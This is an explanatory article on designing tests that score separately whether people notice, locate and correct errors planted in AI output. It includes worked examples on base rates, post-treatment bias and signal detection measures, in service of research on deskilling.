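# Scoring whether people notice, locate and correct errors in AI output

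## Noticing, locating and correcting an error in AI output

Many people now have to decide whether reports, summaries, computer code and advice from AI systems are right. Some don't notice anything wrong. Others suspect an error but never find it, or find it and replace it with something equally false. A test of how well people check AI output can therefore score noticing, locating and correcting an error separately.

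Separate scores are especially useful in research on deskilling, which is the loss of a skill, or the failure to acquire it, because AI does the work that would exercise it. Bainbridge (1983) wrote that operators of automated industrial plants usually have to take over by hand when something has already gone wrong, and so need more skill than average at that moment. People who check AI output are in a similar position, since their skill matters when the AI has failed. If reliance on AI has weakened that skill, separate scores can show whether people have become worse at noticing, locating or correcting errors.

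### One wrong number and four reviewers

Suppose an AI model writes the following passage for a clinic's staff, and a researcher then changes one number in it.

> Ten in every 1,000 patients at the clinic have the disease. Among 1,000 patients, the screening test comes back positive for 9 of the 10 who have it. It also comes back positive for 99 of the 990 who do not. A patient with a positive result therefore has a 90 percent chance of having the disease. The clinic should offer everyone with a positive result a second, more precise test.

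The model originally wrote "about 8 percent" in the fourth sentence. Of the 108 patients with a positive result (9 plus 99), only 9 have the disease, and 9/108 is about 0.083. The researcher's 90 percent is a planted error, one that researchers insert into an output so that they know the right answer.

Four people review the passage. Ann sees nothing wrong and approves it. Ben sends it back with a note that he doesn't trust it, but he can't tell a colleague which sentence bothers him. Carol underlines the fourth sentence and changes 90 percent to 1 percent because only 10 in 1,000 patients have the disease. She is right that the rarity of the disease matters, but she has ignored the positive result. Dan underlines the same sentence, changes 90 percent to "about 8 percent" and leaves the rest alone.

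Noticing is judging that an output contains an error, without necessarily knowing where or what it is. Ben, Carol and Dan all noticed. Localization is identifying where in the output the error is, which only Carol and Dan did. Correction is producing a version that fixes the error and adds no new one. Only Dan did this, and he would have failed if he had also rounded the 99 to 100.

| Reviewer | Noticing | Localization | Correction | Figure after review |
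|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | no | no | no | 90 percent |
| Ben | yes | no | no | 90 percent, with a warning |
| Carol | yes | yes | no | 1 percent |
| Dan | yes | yes | yes | about 8 percent |

Now suppose the researcher records only whether each reviewer "caught the error". If catching means flagging the passage, Ben, Carol and Dan get the same score, although Carol has given the clinic a new wrong number. If it means returning a correct passage, Ann, Ben and Carol all get zero, and the results don't show that they failed in different ways.

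*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) reports that AI models reviewing their own answers detected errors at the highest rate, but their reviews did not make the final answers more accurate. A cheaper, mid-tier model from a different family improved accuracy the most. The result may not carry over to human reviewers, but it shows that ranking reviewers by how often they notice errors can give the reverse of ranking them by the accuracy of the final answers.

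These failures call for different remedies. Ann may need to pay more attention or have more time. Ben could use practice in diagnosis, such as tracing each figure back to the figures it depends on. Carol needs subject knowledge, in this case how to work out what a positive result means when a disease is rare. Telling her to be more careful wouldn't help, since she was already careful.

This matching of failures to remedies is rough, because a low score on one step narrows down the possible causes without settling which one is responsible. Ann may have read every word closely and still missed the error because she has never learned how much the rarity of a disease changes the answer. In a flight simulator study, *Flight Deck Disturbance Management*, Nikolic and Sarter (2007) had 12 airline pilots fly a one-hour scenario with a copilot who was working with the experimenters. The scenario included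 three tasks and events involving the cockpit automation that were likely to lead pilots into error. The pilots often detected a disturbance late and rarely diagnosed it, and many fell back on generic, inefficient ways of recovering. An earlier account of the simulator work, *Beyond Automation Surprises* (Nikolic and Sarter, 2005), attributed the late detection partly to the design of the cockpit's feedback, and the lack of diagnosis to time pressure and gaps in the pilots' knowledge. Better displays might well have improved detection without filling those gaps. Ben seemed to need practice with diagnosis, but the pilots' trouble with that step came partly from missing knowledge.

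### Where the division comes from

Psychologists drew these distinctions long before people were checking AI text. *Prospective issues for error detection* (Blavier, Rouy and colleagues, 2005) describes how research on human error first dealt with the causes and prevention of errors, then turned to what people do after an error has happened. Following Zapf and Reason, the paper defines detection as realizing that an error has occurred, with or without knowing its nature or cause. It also reviews work by Sellen and Norman, who added a step between detection and recovery called identification, which means knowing what the error is like. They held that the three processes are separable, since people can detect an error without identifying it and identify it without recovering from it.

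In the early 1980s, Allwood and Montgomery studied people solving statistical problems and described episodes of "error suspicion", like Ben's, in which the solver is perplexed by a result or procedure but cannot form any hypothesis about what is wrong.

Most of this research studies people catching their own errors, which limits how far it applies to AI output. Someone who absent-mindedly pours milk into a coffee machine can compare what they did with what they meant to do, but the reviewer of an AI-written passage never had the intention behind it. Reviewing AI output is more like detecting another person's errors. Blavier and colleagues cite work by Woods, who found that operators easily catch their own slips in carrying out an action, but that it usually takes an outsider to spot a wrong diagnosis because the people who made it stay fixed on it. They also cite Doireau and colleagues,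 who found that outsiders detect errors more easily when they are experts in the field. If that holds for AI output, reviewers who lose expertise also lose some of their advantage as outsiders.

McBride, Rogers and Fisk applied the scheme to automation in a systematic review of error management, which they define as detecting, understanding and correcting an automated system's errors. They sort the influences on error management into features of the automation, the person and the task, plus a group of "emergent" variables, and identify those that designers and trainers could change. The framework is a good starting point for a study of deskilling because it treats the person's part in an automation failure as a process that can break down at several points.

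Its middle term, however, covers more than localization. Carol and Dan both know where the error is. To understand it fully, they would also have to know how a figure of 90 percent could arise. It is the share of ill patients who test positive (9 of 10), which is easy to confuse with the share of positive patients who are ill. Dan can correct the sentence by counting patients, without thinking of this confusion. The error's actual cause is that a researcher planted it, which no reviewer could work out from the text. A researcher can mark an answer about where the error lies against a known place in the passage, but an answer about why it arose is much harder to mark.

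Studies label the middle step differently, so comparing them means checking what each one required at that step. *Mis-prompt* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether AI models point out errors in the prompts they receive, scores detection, identification and correction separately. To pass identification, a model has to describe the type of error or the reason for it, but doesn't have to say where it is. The benchmark also distinguishes attempting a correction from getting it right. Carol would pass the first and fail the second, while Ben would fail both.

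Much of the evidence from real work comes from anaesthesia, including a good deal from the psychologist Anne-Sophie Nyssen and her colleagues in Liège. Nyssen and Blavier (2006), in *Error detection*, analysed cases from an accident reporting system at two Belgian university hospitals. Anaesthetists discovered errors mainly through the standard check, the routine monitoring they do without suspecting a particular problem. How they discovered an error varied with its type, which in turn varied with the training of the anaesthetist who made it. Brazier (2007), in *Ergonomics journal April 2006*, a short summary of the study, adds that more experienced staff detected a wider range of errors.

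De Keyser, Nyssen and colleagues, in *Anaesthetists and patients faced with the risk of human error*, drew up twenty criteria for judging operating-room equipment. One is whether the device gives any feedback when the user makes an error, and a separate one is whether the user can recover from it. They also looked at 30 problem cases that anaesthetists reported over 16 months. The most common problems in the reports were failures to anticipate and to perceive information, and trouble with diagnosis turned up mainly among anaesthetists in their third year of training. The sample was small and the analysis preliminary, but it suggests that the step at which people fail can differ with experience, which a single overall score would hide.

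Noticing, locating and correcting an error need not happen in that order. In *Recovery uncovered* (2004), a thesis about how people in the chemical process industry recover from failures, detection always came first. Explanation and countermeasures followed in either order, and sometimes one was missing or recurred later. With written output, a reviewer can even have the correction before noticing the error. A reviewer of the clinic passage might stop after the third sentence, work out the patient's chance herself, get 8 percent, and only then read the passage's figure of 90. It is therefore safer to score what a reviewer achieved than to assume a sequence and infer the earlier steps from the later ones.

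### The vocabulary of a test

Incident reports like those from the Belgian hospitals contain only errors that somebody eventually noticed, so they cannot be used to calculate the share that everybody missed. To count misses, a researcher has to know about the errors beforehand, and the most direct way is to plant them.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in AI answers on a large scale to study how AI models use feedback. They had one model minimally change another model's answers by swapping cause and effect, deleting a crucial detail, replacing a name or reversing a logical condition. In one example, a database command meant to delete inactive accounts deletes every account because its condition has been removed. They checked 96 of the altered answers by hand. Among answers to hard questions, mostly about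 software, mathematics and logic, 92.2 percent had become wrong. Among creative writing answers, only 59.4 percent had, so roughly two in five of those changes did not introduce an error.

Some planted errors contradict another part of the same text. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), which tests AI models as reviewers of research manuscripts, one planted error changes a 2.25-fold speed-up to 2.5-fold in one place but leaves the original value in the results section. A reader can catch that error just by comparing the two values. The clinic passage also contains every figure a reviewer needs, but the reviewer has to know how to use them.

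Don-Yehiya and colleagues also prepared simulated user feedback at three levels: that the answer is wrong, what the problem is, and how to fix it. These hints roughly correspond to noticing, locating and correcting an error. With feedback, the smaller of their two models fixed the planted error in 77.9 percent of cases, against 42.7 percent without. Some of the apparent failures to correct were evidently failures at an earlier step, but it is hard to say how many, because one level of feedback gives the answer away. A marked item, which is a test item that shows the reviewer where the error is, applies the same principle to people. It lets a researcher score correcting separately from noticing and locating.

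A test also needs clean items, which contain no error. Ben's unease about the clinic passage is informative only if sound passages don't also make him uneasy. If he distrusts everything, he will flag every planted error without being able to tell good text from bad. The hit rate is the share of faulty items that a person flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean items that the person flags. If Ben flags 15 of 20 faulty passages and 5 of 20 clean ones, his hit rate is 75 percent and his false-alarm rate is 25 percent. A researcher can use these two rates to estimate his sensitivity (d′), which is how well he tells faulty items from clean ones regardless of how readily he flags items, and his response criterion (c), which is how much evidence of error he requires before he flags an item.

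A conditional score is a success rate computed only on items where the previous step succeeded. One of the four reviewers corrected the clinic passage, a rate of 25 percent, but among the two who had located the error the rate was 50 percent. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* reports a conditional rate for two AI reviewers, whose attempted changes were miscorrections at similar rates, 39 and 43 percent. The reviewers differed mostly in which answers they rejected and whether they then made a change.

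A dissociation is a result in which one step declines and another declines much less or not at all. For example, staff who have used an AI system for a year might flag as many faulty passages as before, with no more false alarms, but correct fewer of them. One round of testing measures only the current level of a skill, so detecting a dissociation requires comparing people's scores with their own earlier scores or with those of similar people who did not use the AI.

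## Designing the test so that each step can be scored by itself

The simplest way to test checking skill is to give people AI output with planted errors and ask them to fix whatever is wrong. This works badly for studying deskilling, because people can't correct an error they didn't notice. Ann approved the clinic passage without changing the 90 percent figure, so a researcher can't tell from her approval whether she could have worked out the right one. If a group of people like her corrects fewer errors after a year of using AI, they may have become worse at correcting errors, or they may just be noticing fewer of them.

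Correction also depends on recognition in AI models. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), researchers graded whether a model recognized an error in a chain of reasoning and, one step later, whether it corrected the error. They never saw a model correct an error without first recognizing it.

### Why corrections per noticed error can mislead

An obvious fix is to use a conditional score, such as corrections per noticed error. Suppose a group takes a test with 20 easy errors and 20 hard ones, works with AI for a year, and then takes an equivalent test. Its members get worse at noticing errors, but their skill at correcting them stays the same. On both tests, they correct 90 percent of the easy errors they notice and 40 percent of the hard ones. The table gives averages, which is why it includes fractions.

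| | Easy errors (20) | Hard errors (20) | All errors (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test: noticed | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| First test: corrected | 18 | 4 | 22 |
| First test: corrected per noticed | 90% | 40% | 73% |
| Later test: noticed | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Later test: corrected | 16.2 | 0.8 | 17 |
| Later test: corrected per noticed | 90% | 40% | 85% |

The share of noticed errors that people corrected rose from 73 to 85 percent over a year of AI use because hard errors fell from a third of the errors the group noticed to a tenth. The later score comes almost entirely from errors that are easy to fix, so the rise doesn't show that people got better at correcting.

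The same distortion can hide a real loss of skill. Suppose the group had also become worse at correcting errors over the year, so that it corrected 80 percent of the easy errors it noticed and 30 percent of the hard ones. It would then correct 15 of the 20 errors it noticed, or 75 percent, which is slightly more than at the start.

Scoring easy and hard errors separately would fix the problem in this example, but only because the errors within each class are equally hard. In a real test, difficulty varies within any class a researcher can define. It also varies from person to person, and the same knowledge often helps with both steps. Someone who knows how the rarity of a disease affects test results is more likely both to doubt the 90 percent figure and to correct it.

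Statisticians call the general problem post-treatment bias. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, explain it with an imaginary trial of a civics class that aims to raise voter turnout. A researcher compares only those students whose political interest is low after the class. If the class works, it has raised the interest of the students who were open to persuasion. The treated students who still have low interest are therefore the ones whom hardly anything would persuade, while the untreated students with low interest include many who would have responded. Selecting on interest thus undoes the balance that random assignment created, and the resulting bias can be of any size and in either direction. Of the 75 political science experiments that Montgomery and colleagues reviewed, 35 selected on, or controlled for, something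 that the treatment could have changed. In an experiment that assigns people to work with or without AI, the assignment can change who notices an error, so comparing only the people who noticed can introduce the same bias.

Coppock (2018) examines a very similar case in *Avoiding Post-Treatment Bias in Audit Experiments*. In an earlier experiment, election officials received an email from a sender with either a Latino or a non-Latino white name. They answered 64.8 percent of the emails from Latino names and 70.5 percent of the others. The researchers also compared how friendly the replies were, but they could measure friendliness only when an official replied. An effect on friendliness exists only for officials who would have answered either name, and those officials can't be identified from the data. Coppock calculated that the effect could be anywhere from a fall of 66 points to a rise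 of 65.

He also tried counting every missing reply as unfriendly, which gave a clear fall of 6 points. The equivalent here is to count every unnoticed error as uncorrected, so the group in the example goes from 22 corrections out of 40 to 17. *Matching methods for truncation by death problems* (2021) describes the drawback of such scores in medical studies where some patients die before their outcome can be measured. The score is well defined, but it mixes the treatment's effect on survival with its effect on the outcome. Here it mixes noticing with correcting, which was the original problem with counting corrections.

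To find out what people would have done with errors they never noticed, the researcher has to watch them try to handle those errors, because calculating it would require strong assumptions.

### Showing people where the error is

Two sets of items make it possible to score noticing and correction separately. Unmarked items, some faulty and some clean, test noticing, and marked items test correction. In a marked version of the clinic passage, the fourth sentence would be in bold, with a note that it contains an error. If Ann now writes "about 8 percent", she already knew enough to correct the error and missed it for some other reason. Carol would presumably write 1 percent again.

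In the worked example, marking the errors means that the group is also tested on correcting the hard ones it has stopped noticing. If it still corrects 90 percent of easy errors and 40 percent of hard ones when they are marked, it corrects 18 easy errors and 8 hard ones on both occasions. Its correction score is then 65 percent both times, as it should be when the skill has not changed.

*Proofreading in Young and Older Adults* (Shafto, 2015) used this design to study aging. Shafto had 24 people aged 18 to 24 and 24 people aged 64 to 79 proofread four printed passages of about 350 words each. Two passages were easy narratives and two were harder texts about psychology. She planted 24 errors in each passage, eight each in spelling, grammar and meaning (such as "moon" in place of "sun"). In one easy and one hard passage, bold italics showed where the errors were. Shafto varied which passages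 were marked across participants, so that a difficult passage would not always count against the same condition. Participants had seven minutes for each passage. They wrote in their corrections, and in the unmarked passages they also underlined or circled the faulty words.

Accuracy, the proportion of errors that participants corrected, was 0.83 with marks and 0.59 without. The marks helped most with errors of meaning, raising accuracy by 0.37, compared with 0.19 for grammar and 0.16 for spelling. This makes sense because readers can spot a misspelled word by itself but have to follow the text to notice that "moon" is wrong.

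To compare the two steps, Shafto took missed errors from the unmarked passages and wrong corrections from the marked ones. Participants missed 39% of the unmarked errors and wrongly corrected 7% of the marked ones, so they were much worse at detecting errors than at correcting them. The older adults missed more errors of grammar and meaning than the young adults, but not more spelling errors. They made more wrong corrections with all three types. For spelling, then, the groups differed in correction but not in detection, which would count as a dissociation in a deskilling study. Ordinary proofreading scores would not have shown this difference, because the two groups were about equally accurate overall on unmarked spelling errors.

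That pattern is tentative. The samples were small, and the statistical evidence that age affected the two steps differently disappeared once Shafto controlled for vocabulary. She also compared people of different ages at one time, so she didn't observe anyone's skill declining.

The correction failure rate of 0.07 counts only wrong corrections. Participants failed to correct 0.17 of the marked errors, and they presumably left the other 0.10 alone. A study of deskilling should count these as failures too, because someone who knows where an error is and still cannot fix it has failed to correct it. The failure rate is then 0.17, still less than half the rate for detection.

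Shafto's averages are a real example of the problem with conditional scores. In the unmarked passages, participants detected about 61 percent of the errors and corrected 59 percent. They therefore corrected roughly 97 percent of the errors they detected, which makes correction look almost perfect. In the marked passages, however, they corrected only 83 percent of the errors. Perhaps people mostly notice the errors they can fix. Or perhaps some participants sensed that a word was wrong but couldn't think of the right one and wrote nothing, so the error counted as missed.

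Shafto's design needs two additions for a study of AI output. Its detection score combines noticing and locating an error, because underlining a faulty word requires both. Its passages also had an error about every 15 words, so none were error-free. Scoring noticing separately requires some error-free passages and a question about whether each passage contains an error. To test locating separately, the researcher can tell people that a passage contains one error and ask them to find it.

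Marks may also affect people in ways beyond saving them a search. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had 24 professional translators revise machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch, with or without highlights on suspect words. The researchers had planted 13 critical errors, such as a negated statement or an altered number. Translators who saw highlights edited 16 to 20 percent more of these errors, but highlights also changed how much they edited overall. Those working into Italian edited more than twice as much text as those without highlights, while those working into Dutch edited about a third less. Because each condition had only three translators per language, much of these differences may come from the individual translators.

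The highlights in that study were often wrong. Some marked correct text, some critical errors weren't highlighted, and a few translators reported that they stopped paying attention to the highlights. In a skill test, the marks should always be right, and participants should know this and know that nothing else in the passage needs changing. Otherwise they will keep searching for errors, and the correction score will again depend partly on noticing.

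### Marked errors in tests of AI models

Researchers have used the same method to test AI models, and the results show what a gap between marked and unmarked scores can mean. For *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023), Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues collected more than 2,000 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written to tasks such as sorting words alphabetically, along with the location of the first mistake in each. They asked five models to locate that mistake or report that there was none. The best, GPT-4, was right 52.87 percent of the time.

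They then sent PaLM 2 back to the actual location of its mistake and had it write a different step there and continue to a new answer. This corrected between 18 and 44 percent of the wrong answers, depending on the task. For comparison, sending the model back to a random location corrected between 5 and 22 percent. The paper's title slightly overstates the result, since most of the wrong answers stayed wrong even when the model was given the location. The random comparison is worth copying because it shows that some of the improvement came simply from having another try. People would get the same benefit if they saw a passage first without its mark and then with it, so marked and unmarked items should be different passages.

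These results are out of date, because the models of 2026 are much better at finding errors, at least in computer code, and locations help them much less. Shi, Yang and Chen (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, tested six methods of fault localization, which point to the parts of a program that probably contain a bug. They gave the suggested locations to three AI models that were repairing bugs from two large collections, and compared the repairs with those the same models made unaided. The share of bugs repaired fell in 17 of 18 comparisons and rose in one, with changes ranging from a fall of 4.45 percentage points to a rise of 0.40. None of the changes was statistically significant after adjustment for the number of comparisons, so the locations brought no consistent gain.

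Some of the suggested locations were wrong, but this probably doesn't fully explain the result. When the researchers gave one of the models true locations, taken from known repairs, its success rate rose by only 0.8 to 4.6 percentage points. The models needed little help with location, since they opened a file that needed changing in 88.6 to 99.4 percent of cases without it.

Marking where the errors are helps reviewers a great deal when their main difficulty is finding errors, but hardly at all otherwise. If people in a deskilling study score about the same on marked and unmarked items, they may already be finding nearly every error they can fix, so similar scores don't necessarily mean that the marks failed.

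Shi and colleagues also varied how much information they gave the models. On a set of 500 bugs, one model repaired 73.4 percent unaided, 74.2 percent when given the right file, and 76.2 percent when given the right function or similar unit within the file. A description of the bug's cause raised the figure to 77.8 percent, and the cause and precise location together raised it to 80.0 percent. On a set of larger, more scattered repairs, however, the cause helped slightly less than the precise location. Still, a mark in a test for people should show only where the error is. If the note on the clinic passage also included the fact that the writer had confused two probabilities, Carol would already have a good part of the answer. The marks should also cover the same amount of text in every item, say one sentence, because a mark on a single number leaves less to work out than a mark on a paragraph.

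### Making each answer equally easy to give

Even with separate sets of items, the way people have to answer can change how many errors they report. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 online workers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Participants judged whether a figure next to each table, supposedly extracted by AI, was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and made some wrong. Half of the participants only had to answer "correct" or "incorrect". The other half also had to type in the right value whenever they answered "incorrect".

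Participants who had to supply a value rejected fewer figures. They missed more of the wrong ones but raised fewer false alarms about the right ones. Their overall accuracy was 68 percent, against 66 percent for the others, and the difference disappeared in a statistical model that controlled for who the participants were and how long they spent. This looks like a shift in response criterion with little change in sensitivity. People seem to have wanted more evidence before rejecting a figure because doing so made more work for them.

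The effect was weak, but it could seriously distort the results of a study of deskilling. Suppose that people who have worked with AI for a year have become less willing to type out corrections but are still as good at spotting errors. In a test where choosing "incorrect" opens a text box, they will report fewer errors than a comparison group, and the researcher may mistake their reluctance for a loss of skill.

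Survey researchers have long known about this behavior. Many surveys use filter questions, such as whether the respondent bought any clothes last month, and ask further questions if the answer is "yes". Eckman, Kreuter and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the mechanisms of misreporting to filter questions in surveys*, compared answers from a telephone survey with administrative records. When the follow-up questions came straight after each filter, respondents learned that "yes" meant more questions and began to answer "no". Asking all the filter questions first produced more accurate answers, although the underreporting did not occur everywhere.

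The evidence for grouping filter questions is mixed. In *The effects of asking filter questions in interleafed versus grouped format*, Kreuter, McCulloch and colleagues (2011) found that the format mattered more as the number of filters grew and the follow-up questions got harder. But they found no sign that grouping made answers to the filters more accurate, and respondents left more follow-up questions unanswered in the grouped format. Interviews in *A Qualitative Study on the Effects of Grouped versus Interleafed Filter Questions*, which used parts of the US Consumer Expenditure Survey, suggest that grouping may also be more mentally demanding.

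Beck and colleagues recommend that one group of people judge the AI's suggestions and another group correct those that the first group rejects. This suits an organization that wants clean data. A researcher who wants to know whether the same person has lost one skill and kept another needs both scores from that person, and so has to use different items for each task. The noticing question should then take the same effort whichever answer people give. For example, both answers can lead to the same screen, which asks how confident the person is, and all questions about where the error is can come after the person has judged every passage.

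### Putting the test together

The following procedure combines these precautions. It assumes that the researcher tests people before and after a period of AI use and includes a comparison group that works without AI.

1. Prepare the AI outputs in advance and give every group the same ones. For *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), researchers fixed the AI's plans and drafts before the study began, included some without errors, and planted mistakes that an AI might plausibly make by misreading a task. If people reviewed live output instead, some would happen to get harder errors than others, and over a year the AI model itself would probably change. Each faulty item should contain one planted error that somebody has checked by hand, as in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), so that there is no doubt which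 error a person has found.

2. Divide the items into two test forms of equal difficulty, since people who saw the same passages twice might remember the errors. Try out every error beforehand on people who won't take part in the study. Measure how often they notice it without a mark and how often they correct it with one, because the two can differ widely: "moon" for "sun" is easy to overlook and trivial to fix. Half of each group should take form A before the period of AI use and form B afterwards, and the other half the reverse. Any remaining difference in difficulty then affects both test dates equally.

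3. Within each form, keep separate passages for noticing and for correction. Make a marked and an unmarked version of every faulty passage, and vary which version people get, as Shafto did. Each person should see only one version. The errors in the two sets will then be the same across the whole group, and a difference between the noticing and correction scores cannot come from one set having harder errors.

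4. Take away AI tools from everyone during the test, including people who use them every day, because the aim is to measure what they can do alone. A supervised room is the safest setting. For an online study with 577 participants, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), researchers blocked pasting and recorded clicks and time spent. These measures make it harder to copy an answer from a chatbot, but they can't stop anyone from reading one off a phone. A few practice items will help people who are used to working with AI get accustomed to the format.

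5. Begin with the unmarked passages, faulty and clean ones in random order, and ask only whether each contains an error. When people have judged all of them, show the passages again and ask for the sentence most likely to be wrong. Everyone should answer this for every passage, whatever they answered before, so that nobody can save work by reporting no errors. Keep the set short enough that people don't start skipping questions. If the study also asks what kind of error it is, that question should come last. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, participants pointed to the error before they chose its type from a list, which is sensible because such a list tells people what to look for.

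6. Give the marked passages at the end. They show people what the planted errors look like, and anyone who saw them first would have an advantage in the noticing test. The drawback is that people are more tired by the time they reach the corrections. Since both groups are tired at that point on both test dates, this should matter little to a comparison between them, unless one group tires more easily. Shafto instead gave some participants the marked passages first and others the unmarked ones. That spreads the fatigue evenly, but some people then search for errors after seeing dozens of examples.

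7. Don't tell people how they did until the last test is over. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, participants saw the results of their work only at the end, so that they could not learn from them along the way. In a study of deskilling the wait may be a year or more, because feedback after the first test could teach people the very skill whose decline the second test is meant to detect.

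## Scoring whether people notice that something is wrong

A hit rate means little by itself, because a reviewer who flags every passage scores 100 percent. Readers differ a great deal in how freely they flag things. In *Not all grammar errors are equally noticed*, people who underlined errors in two texts found 54 percent of them. They also underlined an average of 12 words each that were not part of any error, with a range of 0 to 108.

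The hit rate minus the false-alarm rate still changes when the same person becomes more cautious about flagging. Ben, who distrusted the clinic passage without knowing why, flagged 15 of 20 faulty passages and 5 of 20 clean ones, a difference of 50 percentage points. If he had flagged only the passages he felt certain about, say 8 faulty ones and 1 clean one, the difference would have been 35 points, even though he read the same passages and had the same suspicions.

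### Sensitivity and response criterion

Signal detection theory separately measures how well people can distinguish two kinds of things and how readily they report one of them. Radar researchers did much of the early work, and psychologists took it up in the 1950s to study perception. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using it to study how people detect errors in AI output.

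The theory assumes that every passage gives a reader some impression that something is wrong. Faulty passages give a stronger impression on average, but a correct passage that is clumsily written can seem more suspicious than a faulty one that reads fluently. If a researcher could plot the strength of these impressions, correct passages would form one bell curve and faulty passages another, further to the right and overlapping the first. The reader flags any passage whose impression is stronger than some cut-off, called the response criterion.

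Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. The measure of the criterion, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the curves to the cut-off. A researcher can calculate both from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. It is 0 for 50 percent, about 1 for 84 percent and about −1 for 16 percent. Spreadsheets have it built in (NORMSINV in Excel).

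The formulas follow from placing the centre of the clean curve at 0, the centre of the faulty curve at d′, and the cut-off at k. The false-alarm rate is the share of the clean curve above k, so its z is −k. The hit rate is the share of the faulty curve above k, so its z is d′ − k. Subtracting the first z from the second gives d′. Adding them gives d′ − 2k, and multiplying that by −½ gives k − d′/2, the distance from the midpoint to the cut-off.

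For Ben's original rates of 75 and 25 percent, the z values are 0.67 and −0.67. His d′ is 1.35 and his c is 0, so he has no bias toward or against flagging. A positive c means a person is reluctant to flag, and a negative c means they flag readily. A d′ of 0 means a person cannot tell faulty passages from clean ones.

The formulas fail when a rate is 0 or 100 percent, because z is then infinite. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes a remedy, the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 each to the counts of hits and false alarms, and 1 each to the counts of faulty and clean items. With 20 items of each kind, the reviewer who flags everything gets 20.5/21 for both rates, which gives a d′ of 0 and a c of −1.98. Advocates of the correction recommend applying it to everyone, even when their rates are not extreme. It lowers Ben's d′ only from 1.35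 to 1.27, but it changes d′ much more when rates are near 0 or 100 percent. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), one AI model identified every AI-generated portrait, and its d′ was 5.50 before the correction and 3.41 after it.

Published values of c also depend on what the researchers counted as a hit. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a hit is accepting correct advice from an AI and a false alarm is accepting incorrect advice. Switching to that coding leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so a positive c then means reluctance to accept advice.

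### Yes/no answers and graded suspicion

A yes/no question gives one hit rate and one false-alarm rate. If people also say how sure they are, the researcher can calculate several pairs of rates from the same answers. Suppose Ben rates 20 faulty passages and 20 clean ones as certainly sound, probably sound, probably faulty or certainly faulty. He gives these ratings, in that order, to 2, 3, 7 and 8 of the faulty passages and to 9, 6, 4 and 1 of the clean ones.

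| Ratings that count as a flag | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly faulty | 40% | 5% | 1.39 | 0.95 |
| Certainly or probably faulty | 75% | 25% | 1.35 | 0.00 |
| All except certainly sound | 90% | 55% | 1.16 | −0.70 |

Each row shows how Ben would have done with a different criterion. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible criterion produces the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it is another measure of sensitivity. The area is 0.5 for someone guessing and 1 for someone who is never wrong. It also equals the chance that a randomly chosen faulty passage gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. Ben's 20 faulty and 20 clean passages make 400 pairs. The faulty passage gets the more suspicious rating in 320 of them, counting ties the same way,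 so his area is 0.80.

Ratings also let researchers check an assumption behind d′, that the two curves are normal and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that yes/no answers cannot test this. If the assumption is false, d′ changes with the criterion even when the person's ability doesn't. Ben's d′ falls from 1.39 to 1.16 as his criterion loosens, as it would if the faulty curve were somewhat wider than the clean one. A wider faulty curve is plausible because some planted errors are glaring and others subtle, but with so few passages the drop may be due to chance. The area under the curve doesn't require equal widths, so it is the safer measure when a study's groups differ in how readily they flag passages.

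A study can keep the yes/no question and still collect graded answers. In the procedure above, people say whether something is wrong and then rate their confidence, whether they answered yes or no. With three levels of confidence, this gives a six-point scale. When the output contains an error, a "yes" counts as a hit even if the reader objected to a sentence that was sound. Only asking where the error is can reveal this.

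### Experts who checked an AI's scores

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) used graded answers in a planted-error study of an AI system that scores teaching videos. Twelve experts with teaching experience, recruited from universities in Taiwan, watched 12 videos. Before seeing the AI's scores, they scored each video from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy, visual design and whether the pace suited the intended student. In the second round, they saw the AI's score and reasoning for each quality, rated their agreement from 1 to 5, and could revise their own score. The researchers told them to verify the AI's scores because the AI could be wrong, but didn't mention the planted errors.

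Of the 120 AI scores, the researchers had changed 34 by at least two points. They excluded 8 of these because the experts' opinions were unclear or because recognizing the error required knowledge from outside the video. That left 26 valid planted errors, 9 too generous and 17 too harsh. For comparison, they used 80 clean scores, which were unaltered and within a point of the reference score. One researcher had set the reference scores after reviewing the experts' blind ratings, their discussion and the AI's comments.

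If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as a flag, the experts caught 44 percent of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10 percent of the clean scores. They caught 51 percent of the scores that were too generous and 40 percent of those that were too harsh. They caught 29 percent of the errors that were off by two points, 41 percent of those off by three and 55 percent of those off by four. The area under the ROC curve was 0.77.

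Since z is −0.15 for 44 percent and −1.28 for 10 percent, these rates give a d′ of about 1.13 and a c of about 0.72. If the two curves were equally wide, a d′ of 1.13 would correspond to an area of 0.79, so the two measures of sensitivity agree well. At the same 10 percent false-alarm rate, d′ would be 0.73 for errors of two points and 1.41 for errors of four. Sensitivity therefore depends on the errors as well as the people, and values from studies with different errors are not comparable.

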